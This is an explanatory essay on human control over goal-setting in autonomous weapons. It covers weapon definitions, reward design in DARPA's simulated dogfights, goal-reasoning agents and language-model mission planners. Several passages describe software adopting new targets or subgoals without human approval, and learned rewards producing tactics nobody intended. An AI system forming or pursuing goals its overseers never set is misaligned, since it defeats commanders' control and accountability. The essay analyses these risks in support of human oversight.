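# Meaningful human control over goal-setting in autonomous weapons systems

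## What is a goal in an autonomous weapon, and who sets it?

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without a human operator intervening. A much-cited example is the Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles while it searches. According to Enemark's *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, the Harpy surveys a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. Nobody chooses which radar it hits, but people set the area and the time limit, and IAI's engineers decided long before any launch that it would home in on radars.

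All of these people helped set the weapon's goals. A goal is a result that people or software have set the weapon to bring about, at any level from the purpose of a campaign down to the destruction of one target ("objective" means the same). The word doesn't imply that the machine wants or intends anything. Goal-setting means deciding, ranking, changing or ending those goals. Somebody or something has to do this even for a weapon that nobody steers.

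Governments have debated how to define these weapons since 2014, when talks opened in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. By December 2025, the draft definition in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) included a third verb, "identify". In September, a few delegations had insisted on "identify", while several others supported only "select" and "engage", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin that follows the talks. Read literally,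 the extra verb narrows the definition by excluding a weapon whose operator identifies the possible targets and whose software then picks among them.

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress, wrote that international forums still had no agreed definition. In September, the expert group reached consensus on the basic elements of one, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026).

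The British government has used a much stricter test, under which an autonomous system must be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Enemark objects that this seems to cover only some highly sophisticated AI of the future, and urges Britain to move closer to the American wording. The American test depends on who picks the target, while the British test depends on whether a machine can take a general aim and work out the rest, which is much closer to a question about goals. The experts' draft follows the American approach and clarifies that a weapon stays within the definition even when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. A weapon can therefore be autonomous even if people set every goal down to the type of vehicle.

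### Approving, supervising, leaving alone

In a hypothetical case, an army sends a loitering munition to attack air-defence vehicles in an area of 10 km by 10 km. The munition may search for two hours and strike at most four times. Many loitering munitions, such as the Harpy, destroy themselves on the first hit, but this one carries four small guided charges and releases them one at a time. How much a person does after launch can vary a good deal without any change to the aircraft.

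In one version, the munition sends back a picture of each vehicle it finds and releases a charge only after an operator approves. Enemark calls this a "green-light" arrangement, with a presumption against attacking built into the system. Under the American classification, the munition is a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator can select a target without seeing it. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) describe a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds, relies entirely on sensors and computers, and leaves the guidance to the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still consider this meaningful human control.

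In another version, the munition attacks whatever matches its instructions unless the operator stops it. The Department of Defense calls such a weapon "operator-supervised" and requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. To do so, the operator needs a working radio link and enough time to react. The department classes these weapons as autonomous because they can strike without further human input.

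The army can also switch the link off and leave the munition alone until its two hours run out. The Harpy can work this way. The limits on time and area still hold, but Enemark worries that the weapon apparently cannot call off its dive if people come close to the radar.

In American policy, the line between a semi-autonomous and an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. If an operator picks four vehicles off a satellite image and sends a munition after those four, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead enters a type of vehicle and a square on the map, the same munition is autonomous. This makes the categories easy to confuse, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that public debate routinely conflates them.

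### The ladder of goals

An order to destroy air-defence vehicles rests on a commander's reasons and, above those, a government's. Carrying it out requires hundreds of small choices about where to fly and when to fire. The table shows these levels in simplified form for the invented munition. Real headquarters have more layers, and the same person may work at several of them.

| Level | Who normally decides | In the example | What the machine receives |
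|---|---|---|---|
| Political aim | Government | Halt an invasion | Nothing |
| Commander's intent | Senior commander | Transport aircraft can cross the valley at dawn | Nothing directly; staff turn it into mission parameters |
| Mission | Commander and operator | Destroy air-defence vehicles in the square within two hours, with four strikes at most | Map coordinates, a time limit, a cap on strikes |
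| Target profile | Engineers build it; commander or operator selects it | One type of air-defence vehicle | A stored sensor signature or a trained recognition program |
| Single attack | Operator, if the weapon needs approval; otherwise the machine | This vehicle, now | An approval signal, or a match between sensor data and profile |
| Manoeuvre | The machine, under control software that engineers wrote | Turn, descend, approach from the south | Flight commands that its own software calculates |

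The top two levels never reach the munition. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, and commanders write it for people, who choose their own means within it. A lieutenant who finds the valley already empty of air defences can recall the order's purpose and do something more useful. The munition has only coordinates, a time limit, a cap and a profile, so it lacks anything the staff did not turn into one of those. The Department of Defense still judges the result against commander's intent, although nobody has loaded that intent into the munition. The department's directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise to break off or ask the operator for more input. It also measures "unintended engagements" partly against commander's intent.

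The translation is even less exact in the target profile, which describes what a weapon may attack in terms that a sensor can detect, such as a radar frequency, an outline or a heat pattern. The British campaign group Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) calls this "proxy data", a good term because the weapon matches only the proxy, never the military fact behind it. Enemark makes the same point about rifles. A sensor may register an object of the right size and shape without establishing who is carrying it or why. A reviewer should therefore ask what else, including people, could fit the profile. Article 36 adds that the levels interact. If the army in the example widened the profile from one type of air-defence vehicle to any tracked vehicle, an area of 100 square kilometres and a duration of two hours that might have been tolerable before could well be too much.

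Some would set part of this level by treaty. In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature" (ICRC 2026). An air-defence vehicle would qualify because it is military however it is used. A farmhouse that troops use as a command post would not, although an army may lawfully attack it today because of that use.

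By the time an operator enters a square on a map, other people have already narrowed what the weapon can be used for. Engineers, the people most easily forgotten on this ladder, may build the profile years before a commander picks it from a menu. For most new autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense requires three of its most senior officials to approve the system before formal development and three again before fielding. It also requires a fresh review if a later version has substantially different missions or targets. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive that sets these requirements within 90 days of 5 June, but no revision appears to have become public by early December.

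In the example, people have set the purpose, the type of target, the area, the two hours and the limit of four. The munition's software determines the search path, whether a doubtful sensor reading counts as a match, and the timing and angle of each attack. These decisions don't sound much like choosing goals.

But suppose the square contains six matching vehicles. The weapon then needs a way to rank them. If the engineers wrote a rule to strike the nearest first, they did the ranking, without knowing about this mission. The two vehicles that most threaten the transport aircraft may be at the far end, and the munition may use its four charges before it reaches them. Each strike would hit a genuine air-defence vehicle within the mission parameters, but the commander's purpose would still fail. Ranking is part of goal-setting, so even this simple weapon does some of it, under a rule the commander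 may not know about.

### The law and the single attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places its duties on states, warring parties and individuals, and the experts' draft states that it places none on machines. Three of these duties come up often in debates about autonomous weapons. Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out attacks to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as checking the target, changing the time of the strike or calling it off. In the invented case, distinction concerns whether the profile separates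 air-defence vehicles from lorries, proportionality concerns what happens when a matching vehicle is parked beside a block of flats, and precaution concerns whether anyone could know about the flats in time. Proportionality also depends on the higher-level goals, because nobody can weigh the advantage of destroying a vehicle without some idea of what its destruction is meant to achieve.

The phrase "meaningful human control" developed around these duties. Horowitz and Scharre trace it to a 2013 report by Article 36 on British policy, and by May 2014 it was a major theme of the first CCW talks. It means that people must keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for a weapon's use of force for their control to be real. How much is enough is still disputed. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase could become "an empty platitude", and Article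 36 itself described it in 2017 as a placeholder.

From early on, the debate was about individual attacks. Article 36 pressed states to guarantee control over "individual attacks", and other advocates held that the law already implies human judgment in every individual decision to use lethal force. They had good reasons to focus on this level. Enemark and others call selecting a target and firing at it the critical functions, because these most directly bring about violence. Hardly anyone objects to software that handles take-off or navigation. It is also hardest to assign blame for the critical functions. If the munition hits an ambulance, people designed, tested and launched it, but no person chose the ambulance as a target, and critics fear an "accountability gap" in which nobody answers for the death.

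Article 36 also worried that autonomy would encourage governments to stretch the legal meaning of "attack". The hypothetical munition could be seen as carrying out four attacks, or its launch could be counted as a single attack. If the launch is the attack, one human decision covers 100 square kilometres for two hours, and requiring human control over each attack would mean requiring only a person at the launcher.

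Control over goals is separate from control over individual strikes, because a person can have either without the other. Suppose software lists and ranks the vehicles, and an operator approves all four strikes after seeing that each target is a genuine air-defence vehicle. The approvals are real, but no person has considered whether these four vehicles are the ones that matter for the crossing at dawn. Now suppose a commander carefully sets the purpose, profile, area and hours, then switches off the link. The commander has a large say in what the weapon is for but no say in any particular strike. It is not obvious which of the two has more control, and a rule written only about attacks would favour the operator.

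Software is also moving toward higher-level decisions. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the official definition should cover both drones and the programs that combine sensor feeds, assign targets and direct many drones at once. With the future weapons it describes, a person can "give the system a goal, and it works out how to achieve it". According to the paper, nobody has yet fielded a complete system of this kind, though Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone still takes three to six people, and a commander decides whether to attack. If planning software also came to choose the area and the type of vehicle to target, an operator could still approve every strike, but no person would have set the mission.

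## How do machines turn given goals into new ones?

Even simple software can generate goals that nobody stated, as a route planner does whenever it adds a waypoint. The new goals are less predictable when engineers train a system to raise a score or design it to switch goals during a mission, and when a language model drafts tasks from a commander's statement of purpose. Human control depends partly on where a new goal comes from and whether anyone sees it in time to reject it.

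### Planners and subgoals

Planning software needs a description of the present situation, a description of the situation its user wants (the goal), and a model of what each available action requires and changes. It then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal. In the classical version, the planner can't change the goal, as Aha explains in *Goal Reasoning* (2018), an overview of work at the US Naval Research Laboratory.

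It can add subgoals, though, based on what each action requires. Suppose the loitering munition must destroy a vehicle behind a ridge. A strike requires a clear view of the target, so the planner adds the subgoal of reaching a point that has one. The only such point lies within range of another air-defence vehicle. If the action model includes attacking threats, the planner may add destroying that vehicle as a further subgoal. The munition would then use one of the four charges on a target that nobody had put first. If the engineers had listed flying as the only way to deal with threats, the planner would have looked for a detour or reported that it had no plan.

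The list of actions therefore limits the subgoals as much as the original goal does. Engineers can also write the subgoals themselves. Aha cites TacAir-Soar, a 1990s program that flew simulated military aircraft. Its developers gave it a hierarchy of goals that encoded doctrine, missions and tactics, along with rules for handling interruptions. In the extreme case, such a hierarchy would hold every goal the aircraft could need, and the software would only look up the right one. Somebody would then have to foresee every situation.

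Planning is the most familiar of these techniques and the easiest to check. The software produces the plan before launch, so an operator can read it and remove a subgoal. If the software replans in flight while the communications link is off, the last person who could have ruled out the new subgoal is the engineer who wrote the list of actions the software can plan with.

### Rewards and what they leave out

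In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function that gives the system's behaviour a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts that behaviour over many attempts to raise the score. The score stands in for what the engineers want, so where the two differ, the system learns behaviour that raises the score instead of behaviour the engineers want.

Dogfighting is a well-documented military example. In 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Air Combat Evolution (ACE), and in August 2020 it held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents flew simulated F-16s against one another. An agent from the company Heron Systems won, and according to DARPA (2023) it then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Lockheed Martin's agent came second, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues,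 2021) lists its rewards term by term.

The contest itself had simple scoring rules. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone extending from the aircraft's nose. The damage per second was (3,000 − d)/2,500, where d is the distance in feet, so it fell from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft that dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet lost. If neither aircraft had won after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

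An untrained agent learns almost nothing from such a score because it rarely points the aircraft's nose at the enemy, and so rarely scores. The Lockheed Martin team therefore used advice from fighter pilots to add "shaped" rewards, which are smaller scores for intermediate steps. The team trained three policies, each with its own reward. A policy is a learned rule that turns observations into movements of the aircraft's controls. Ten times a second, another network, the policy selector, chose which of the three should fly.

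One policy, Control Zone, was rewarded for getting into the classic position behind the enemy's tail, where the enemy can do little about it. The other two, the Aggressive Shooter and the Conservative Shooter, had a simpler term instead, −(θ/180)^(4/9), where θ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the enemy. This term is highest, at zero, when the nose points straight at the enemy, whichever way the enemy is facing.

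Control Zone's position term is about +1 when the agent is directly behind the enemy and pointing at it, and about −1, its lowest value, when the two meet head on. The shooters' term is 0 in both cases. Pope and colleagues report that, as a result, the shooter policies learned to attack from every side, including head on.

A separate term penalised the shooters for sitting in the enemy's line of fire, including during a head-on pass. But neither shooter was penalised for flying too close, although a human pilot in a nose-to-nose gun duel has to think about a collision. Control Zone did have a penalty for flying too close, but it applied only to approaches from behind, to stop it from overshooting. In its match against a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course, the complete agent won all five fights. It took aggressive shots from head on and from the side, and it exploited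 the pilot's mistakes.

Whether this reward was misspecified depends on the standard. It worked well by the contest's score, and the team reached that result deliberately. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of each policy, and the engineers adjusted the rewards until they were satisfied. The reward was a poorer match for real air combat. The simulator gave every agent the enemy's exact position and speed, with no sensor error. An air force also wants its aircraft back, but the contest gave no points for that beyond those for winning.

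Copying the true goal into the reward doesn't solve the problem either. The team trained one version of the policy selector on little more than hits scored and hits taken, which is close to how the contest kept score. In 300 test fights, it won 91 more than it lost. Two versions with the same three policies, but whose selector's reward also included terms for aim and altitude, won 119 and 126 more than they lost. Their training started from somewhat different positions, so the extra terms may not explain the whole gap. Still, engineers have a good reason to use an approximate reward, because a system may learn poorly from the exact one. Each approximation can then favour a tactic that nobody had in mind.

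Even a penalty that everyone agrees on can be outweighed by other rewards. The selector's reward subtracted up to four points for flying near or below the minimum altitude, yet an early version lost 5 of 100 fights against the Aggressive Shooter by flying below it. The version that went to the final never did so in 300 test fights, but that doesn't guarantee it never would.

DARPA then moved from the simulator to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly with a pilot on board. In 2023, AI algorithms flew it against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, the first such test in the air, as DARPA announced in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres before moving to nose-to-nose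 engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

The head-on geometry of 2020 came back, but under rules that the simulated contest had lacked. Air Force training rules set norms of safety and ethics for aircrew, and the AI broke none of them, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time and, Gizmodo reports, never had to during the dogfights. The point of the 2020 contest had been to see who won. Breaking Defense reported that Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said that question didn't capture what the new tests had accomplished.

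Designers can add a safety rule to such a system as another penalty in the reward, which training weighs against everything else, or as a limit outside the learned policy, such as a pilot who can switch the software off. Only the outside limit applies regardless of what the policy has learned. The X-62A's good record is evidence about the software, rules and pilot together, and weaker evidence of what the software would do alone.

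These were research flights, which continued in 2024, according to DARPA's programme page, *ACE*. The Air Force wants to use the results in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It expects to field more than a thousand of these drones within a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

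Nobody can read a learned preference for head-on attacks from a network's weights the way an operator reads a plan. A person can reject the preference during training, by watching what the policy does and changing the reward, or in testing, by declining to field the policy. Testers have to be careful about what they approve, because the same network can behave differently on different hardware. Pope and colleagues found that changing the type of graphics processor changed a network's outputs by about a millionth. At fifty control inputs a second, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss, and the team had to round the numbers to fix the problem. On the X-62A, the pilot could also reject the learned behavior in flight. A drone has no pilot on board, so someone would have to do this over a radio link.

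### Agents that form goals during a mission

The dogfighting agent's overall aim stayed the same from take-off to the end of the fight. Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues point out that most planners also receive their goals at the start and never change them. Goal reasoning is a branch of AI research on agents that form, choose and drop their own goals while operating.

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, presented an early agent of this kind, called ARTUE, short for Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events. They tested it in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator in which US Navy officers train for anti-submarine warfare. The agent runs a loop. The case of a cargo ship caught by bad weather, an example from the same research group, shows how it works:

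1. The planner produces a plan to deliver the cargo and, for each step, an expectation of what the world should look like afterwards.
2. The agent compares its observations with the expectation. Signs of a storm appear that the plan did not predict, and this mismatch counts as a discrepancy.
3. The agent looks for an explanation, in this case an approaching storm.
4. A rule connects that explanation with a new goal, "ship sheltered", and attaches a level of importance to it.
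5. The agent adds the new goal to those already pending and chooses which one to give the planner. If shelter outranks delivery, the ship runs for shelter and the cargo waits.

Aha gives Michael Cox's formal description of goal change, a function β(s, g) → g′ that takes the current situation s and current goal g and returns a goal g′ that may differ from g.

Human experts had written ARTUE's rules for the fourth step, including one that ships should shelter from storms, so the agent didn't need an order that day to shelter the ship. Molineaux and colleagues found that the agent could perform well in the navy scenarios and that every component, from explanation to goal management, contributed to the result. The experiment supports the loop as a way of coping with surprises when the rules are good, but it didn't test how an agent would get good rules without experts.

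*Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) describes an agent, T-ARTUE, that used stored examples instead of hand-written rules. Each example paired a past situation with the goal an expert had chosen for it. When a new situation resembled a stored one, the agent reused that goal. The less the new situation resembled any stored one, the more likely the agent was to ask the expert. After each run, the expert could also criticise the agent's choices of goals.

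The researchers trained T-ARTUE on two scenarios. "Sub Hunt" involved submarines, mines and a ship in distress, and "Iceberg" involved a storm, an iceberg and a sinking vessel. With full criticism, T-ARTUE reached 90% of the benchmark set by ARTUE with its expert rules after 5 trials of Sub Hunt and 15 of Iceberg. Over 30 training trials, it asked an average of 26.9 questions in Sub Hunt and 11.2 in Iceberg, with 90% of the Iceberg questions coming in the first ten trials. The "expert" was a program that always had the right answer and could not tire, so a human might do less well.

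T-ARTUE's mistakes are more informative than its scores. It could learn to seek shelter partly because a helicopter was at certain coordinates. It could also sail past a ship that was asking for help and continue with its cargo, because it didn't treat the request as an important difference from earlier cases. When the researchers removed the criticism and left only the agent's own questions, some runs failed catastrophically because the questions could not correct a wrong assumption from early in training. An agent that consults a person only when its confidence is low won't ask about a wrong goal that it is confident in.

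Later naval work moved goal reasoning from a training simulator to a physical vehicle. Aha describes a 19-kilogram underwater vehicle ordered to survey an area and return. When its software received sonar pings from another vessel, it inferred that the vessel was conducting a hostile search and adopted a new goal, to retreat to a safe point. Once the pinging stopped, it resumed the survey. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in Chesapeake Bay, though the other vessel was simulated there too. The researchers had decided in advance that retreat was the right response to pings, so the trials tested whether the vehicle would follow that rule, not whether it would form a sensible goal in a situation its designers had never considered.

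The Tactical Battle Manager comes closer to a weapon. *A Goal Reasoning Agent for Controlling UAVs in Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat*, by Floyd, Karneeb and colleagues, describes how it controls drones that serve as wingmen to a human pilot in simulated long-range air combat. The agent scores from 0 to 1 how far the situation satisfies each of several "desires", such as staying safe or disrupting enemy movements. A goal is a preferred set of those scores.

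According to Aha, the researchers ran 200 simulated fights of four aircraft against four. The agent beat RIPR, a program designed with the help of former fighter pilots, 165 times and lost 5 times, and the other 30 fights ran out of time. Against a stripped-down version of itself, it won 127 and lost 50. The full agent changed goals about five times as often as a version that reacted only to incoming missiles. One of the most frequent reasons for a change was an "opportunistic target", meaning that a more viable target had turned up. The software can therefore change which target it attacks in the middle of a fight.

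Fighter pilots who led one to three of these drones in the simulator reported a lower workload and liked their software teammates overall. Winning and pleasing the pilot both have value, but they don't show that a pilot would have agreed to each new target if asked at the time.

Aha notes that an agent would not need to manage its own goals if an operator were always available to control it continuously. But an underwater vehicle may be out of contact for weeks. Goal reasoning is therefore most useful where asking for permission is hardest, which is a problem for anyone who wants a human to approve each new goal.

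Where a link exists, the natural place for a person to approve a goal is between the fourth and fifth steps, after the agent has formed the goal and before the planner receives it. A later design from Aha's laboratory offers more places to stop because it separates forming a goal, selecting it, generating possible plans, committing to one and carrying it out. Designers could make the software wait for a person between any of these stages. The pilot of the Tactical Battle Manager can overrule it at any time by ordering a different goal, but the software can also adopt a new goal without approval. Without a link, any refusal has to come from the people who write or review the rules before launch. All of this is still research, limited to simulators and a few sea trials.

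### Language models as mission planners

A language model can now draft the translation of commander's intent into a mission, which is normally the work of staff officers.

In military planning, a course of action is a proposed way to carry out a mission. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, a research system by Goecks and colleagues that uses a language model to produce courses of action. The developers put military doctrine and expert knowledge into the model's prompt, without retraining the model. A commander enters the mission as text or images, and within seconds the model returns courses of action, which it can then refine.

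Suppose a commander says that transport aircraft must be able to cross the valley at dawn. A model might propose destroying the air-defence vehicles, jamming their radars, and blocking the road along which replacements could arrive. Blocking the road, which the commander never mentioned, may be a good idea, or it may trap civilians who are trying to leave. The commander's instruction gives no basis for deciding whether to do it. ARTUE could choose only among kinds of goal that its planner already accepted. A language model can propose any task that can be put into words, so its user cannot inspect a complete list of possible goals in advance.

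Of the techniques for setting goals at this level, language models have moved fastest toward military offices. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists several American programmes:

| Programme | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Llama, Scale AI's adaptation of a Meta model | November 2024 | Courses of action, analysis of adversaries, strategic planning |
| Thunderforge, by Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft | March 2025 | Wargaming, courses of action and planning for a whole theatre of war |
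| Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI | July 2025 | AI agents for planning, targeting, and command and control |

Scale AI offers Defense Llama through its Donovan platform, and the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific have piloted Thunderforge. Both are planning tools for staff, far from a weapon that takes its mission from a language model. The July contracts come closer, since they mention targeting and agents (software that carries out a series of steps on its own).

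*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes recent studies that put frontier language models into simulated military crises, where the models produced strategic responses and assessed how a conflict might escalate. The paper predicts that such models will play an important part in future wargames and automated decision support, which is plausible. The studies show that the models can handle complicated scenarios, but they don't show whether a proposed task serves the purpose a particular commander had in mind. The dogfighting engineers could count hits, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how faithfully a task follows a commander's intent.

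Approval happens when the commander accepts a course of action, before staff or software turn it into mission parameters. Approving the whole plan is easy. To refuse the roadblock, the commander has to notice it among perhaps dozens of tasks and know why the model included it. If the model's output went straight to software that assigns targets, the commander could refuse a task only if the designers had built in a pause for review.

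## What makes human control over goals meaningful?

A commander who accepts a plan without reading it has approved its goals only in name. Horowitz and Scharre describe an extreme case in which a person sits in a room and presses a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on, without knowing the target or the reason for firing. The main accounts of meaningful human control differ over what this person lacks. These accounts mostly concern attacks, so applying them to goals takes some adjustment.

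### What the person in charge must know and do

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the report that introduced the phrase, gave meaningful human control three elements, which Horowitz and Scharre summarise:

- Information: the operator and the planners need to know the target area, why anyone or anything has suggested a particular object as a target, the mission's objectives, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the attack.
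- Action: a human operator must do something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Objectives appear here only as something the operator has to know. None of the three elements specifies who chooses them or may change them. This gap hardly mattered in 2013, because commanders chose objectives as a matter of course, but it matters more once planning software can propose them.

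Horowitz and Scharre derived three conditions for meaningful human control from how armed forces already use weapons. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Engineers must design and test the weapon, and the armed forces must train its operators, so that control is effective.

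Horowitz and Scharre rejected a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on these weapons. In 2014 the committee wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without full awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A definition that almost no weapon in history could meet doesn't help identify what is new about autonomy. Any standard for human control over goals needs to avoid the same problem.

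Horowitz and Scharre's example of a squad sent into a building bears more directly on goals. A senior commander sets the rules of engagement, a local commander authorises the mission, and a soldier in a doorway has a fraction of a second to decide whether to fire. Horowitz and Scharre consider all three decisions meaningful, and each person is responsible for his or her own part.

However, their test of sufficient information is whether a person knows enough to judge if the action is lawful, which is too narrow for goals. A commander may know enough to be sure that an air-defence vehicle is a lawful target, but too little to tell whether destroying it will help transport aircraft cross the valley at dawn.

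Roff and Moyes (2016) address goals more directly in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They want predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with a chance to intervene; and accountability. For them, transparency includes clear "goals, subgoals and constraints" that operators can understand, and a way to find out which goals and subgoals the system used. If the user's goal changes, the system must be adjusted to match and must give the user some assurance that this has happened. A planner could meet this standard much more easily than the dogfighting network.

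Roff and Moyes divide control into three periods. Before hostilities, it depends on design, purchasing and training, and this is when engineers build the target profile and write any rule for ranking targets. During an attack, a commander weighs what the weapon will probably do in that place against the risk of unwanted results. Afterwards, courts and superiors hold people to account, and people behave differently in the earlier periods because they expect this.

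For the last period, they would treat the weapon as a tool, so that existing rules on commanders still apply. Roff has also compared near-term autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that armed forces use to find mines. An operator who failed to train such an animal properly could be guilty of dereliction of duty.

Roff and Moyes insist that control must reach the tactical level, where soldiers carry out attacks. An order from a strategic headquarters is not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. They concede that nobody has settled where one attack ends and the next begins. Still, on their view, control over a mission's goals is an additional demand, and meeting it well can't make up for missing control over the attacks.

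### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) started from the philosophical question of when people are responsible for their actions. They took their answer, guidance control, from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A person has guidance control over an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a good reason to go into the street and help a stranger but be unable to, so the process doesn't respond to that reason. Someone who acts after brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are another person's.

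Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the "process" to include machines, so a weapon counts as part of the process through which a commander acts. The two conditions then become tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to explain what separates knowledge from a lucky true belief. Suppose a viewer sees Roger Federer serving for the match in a Wimbledon final against Rafael Nadal, and switches off the television, convinced that Federer has won. In fact rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing the previous year's final between the same two players. Later, play resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief was true and there was evidence for it, but the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. For Nozick, a person S knows a true proposition P only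 if S believes it and two further conditions hold:

- If P were false, S would not believe P.
- If P were true, S would believe P.

A weapon has to track two things in this way. It must track the facts, such as whether children are present at the target. It must also track people's reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. For the loitering munition from the earlier example, the second demand could be written like this:

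- If the dawn crossing did not depend on destroying this vehicle, the munition would not attack it.
- If the crossing did depend on it, the munition would attack it.

A rule to strike the nearest vehicle first fails this test even when it works. If the four nearest vehicles happen to be the ones threatening the transport aircraft, every strike serves the commander's purpose. But the munition would have hit the four nearest vehicles wherever the threat lay, so it chose the right targets only by coincidence, just as the television viewer was right only by coincidence.

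Good results can hide such a failure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies without error. It was relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures and none of the husky pictures. Similarly, a weapon trained on air-defence vehicles parked along tree lines might be detecting trees, and more tests along tree lines would increase confidence in it without exposing the problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that a system be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons. They accept that it need not be perfect and that people may have to set a threshold for adequate reliability.

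The reasons can belong to designers, programmers, lawmakers or anyone else in the chain, not only the operator, as long as the reasons are human and relevant. A weapon could therefore disregard its operator in some circumstances and still be under meaningful human control. A weapon under such control could also serve a terrible goal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, to gain an advantage. The weapon does what she wants, and she is to blame for an unlawful attack. On their account, meaningful control is necessary for a weapon to be acceptable but doesn't make its goals good.

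Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the tracking condition should require a system to track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action, rather than people's motives. He adds that designing for the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic. The commander in the example has a motive for the unlawful attack but no good reason for it. Veluwenkamp's reading would bring "controlled" closer in meaning to "justified". For weapons, there is a case for keeping the two concepts separate, because a court needs to be able to find that a war criminal was in full control.

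Tracing requires a link between what a weapon does and at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may justly blame them for those effects. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

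Different people may each meet one condition without anyone meeting both. Programmers may know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, and it can arise even when everyone involved acts in good faith. The nearest-first rule is an example at the level of goals. The engineers know about the rule and the commander knows about the crossing, but neither knows about both.

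Closing the gap is demanding for commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular battlespace, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can now do all this merely because an official procedure requires it.

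### Distant reasons and immediate ones

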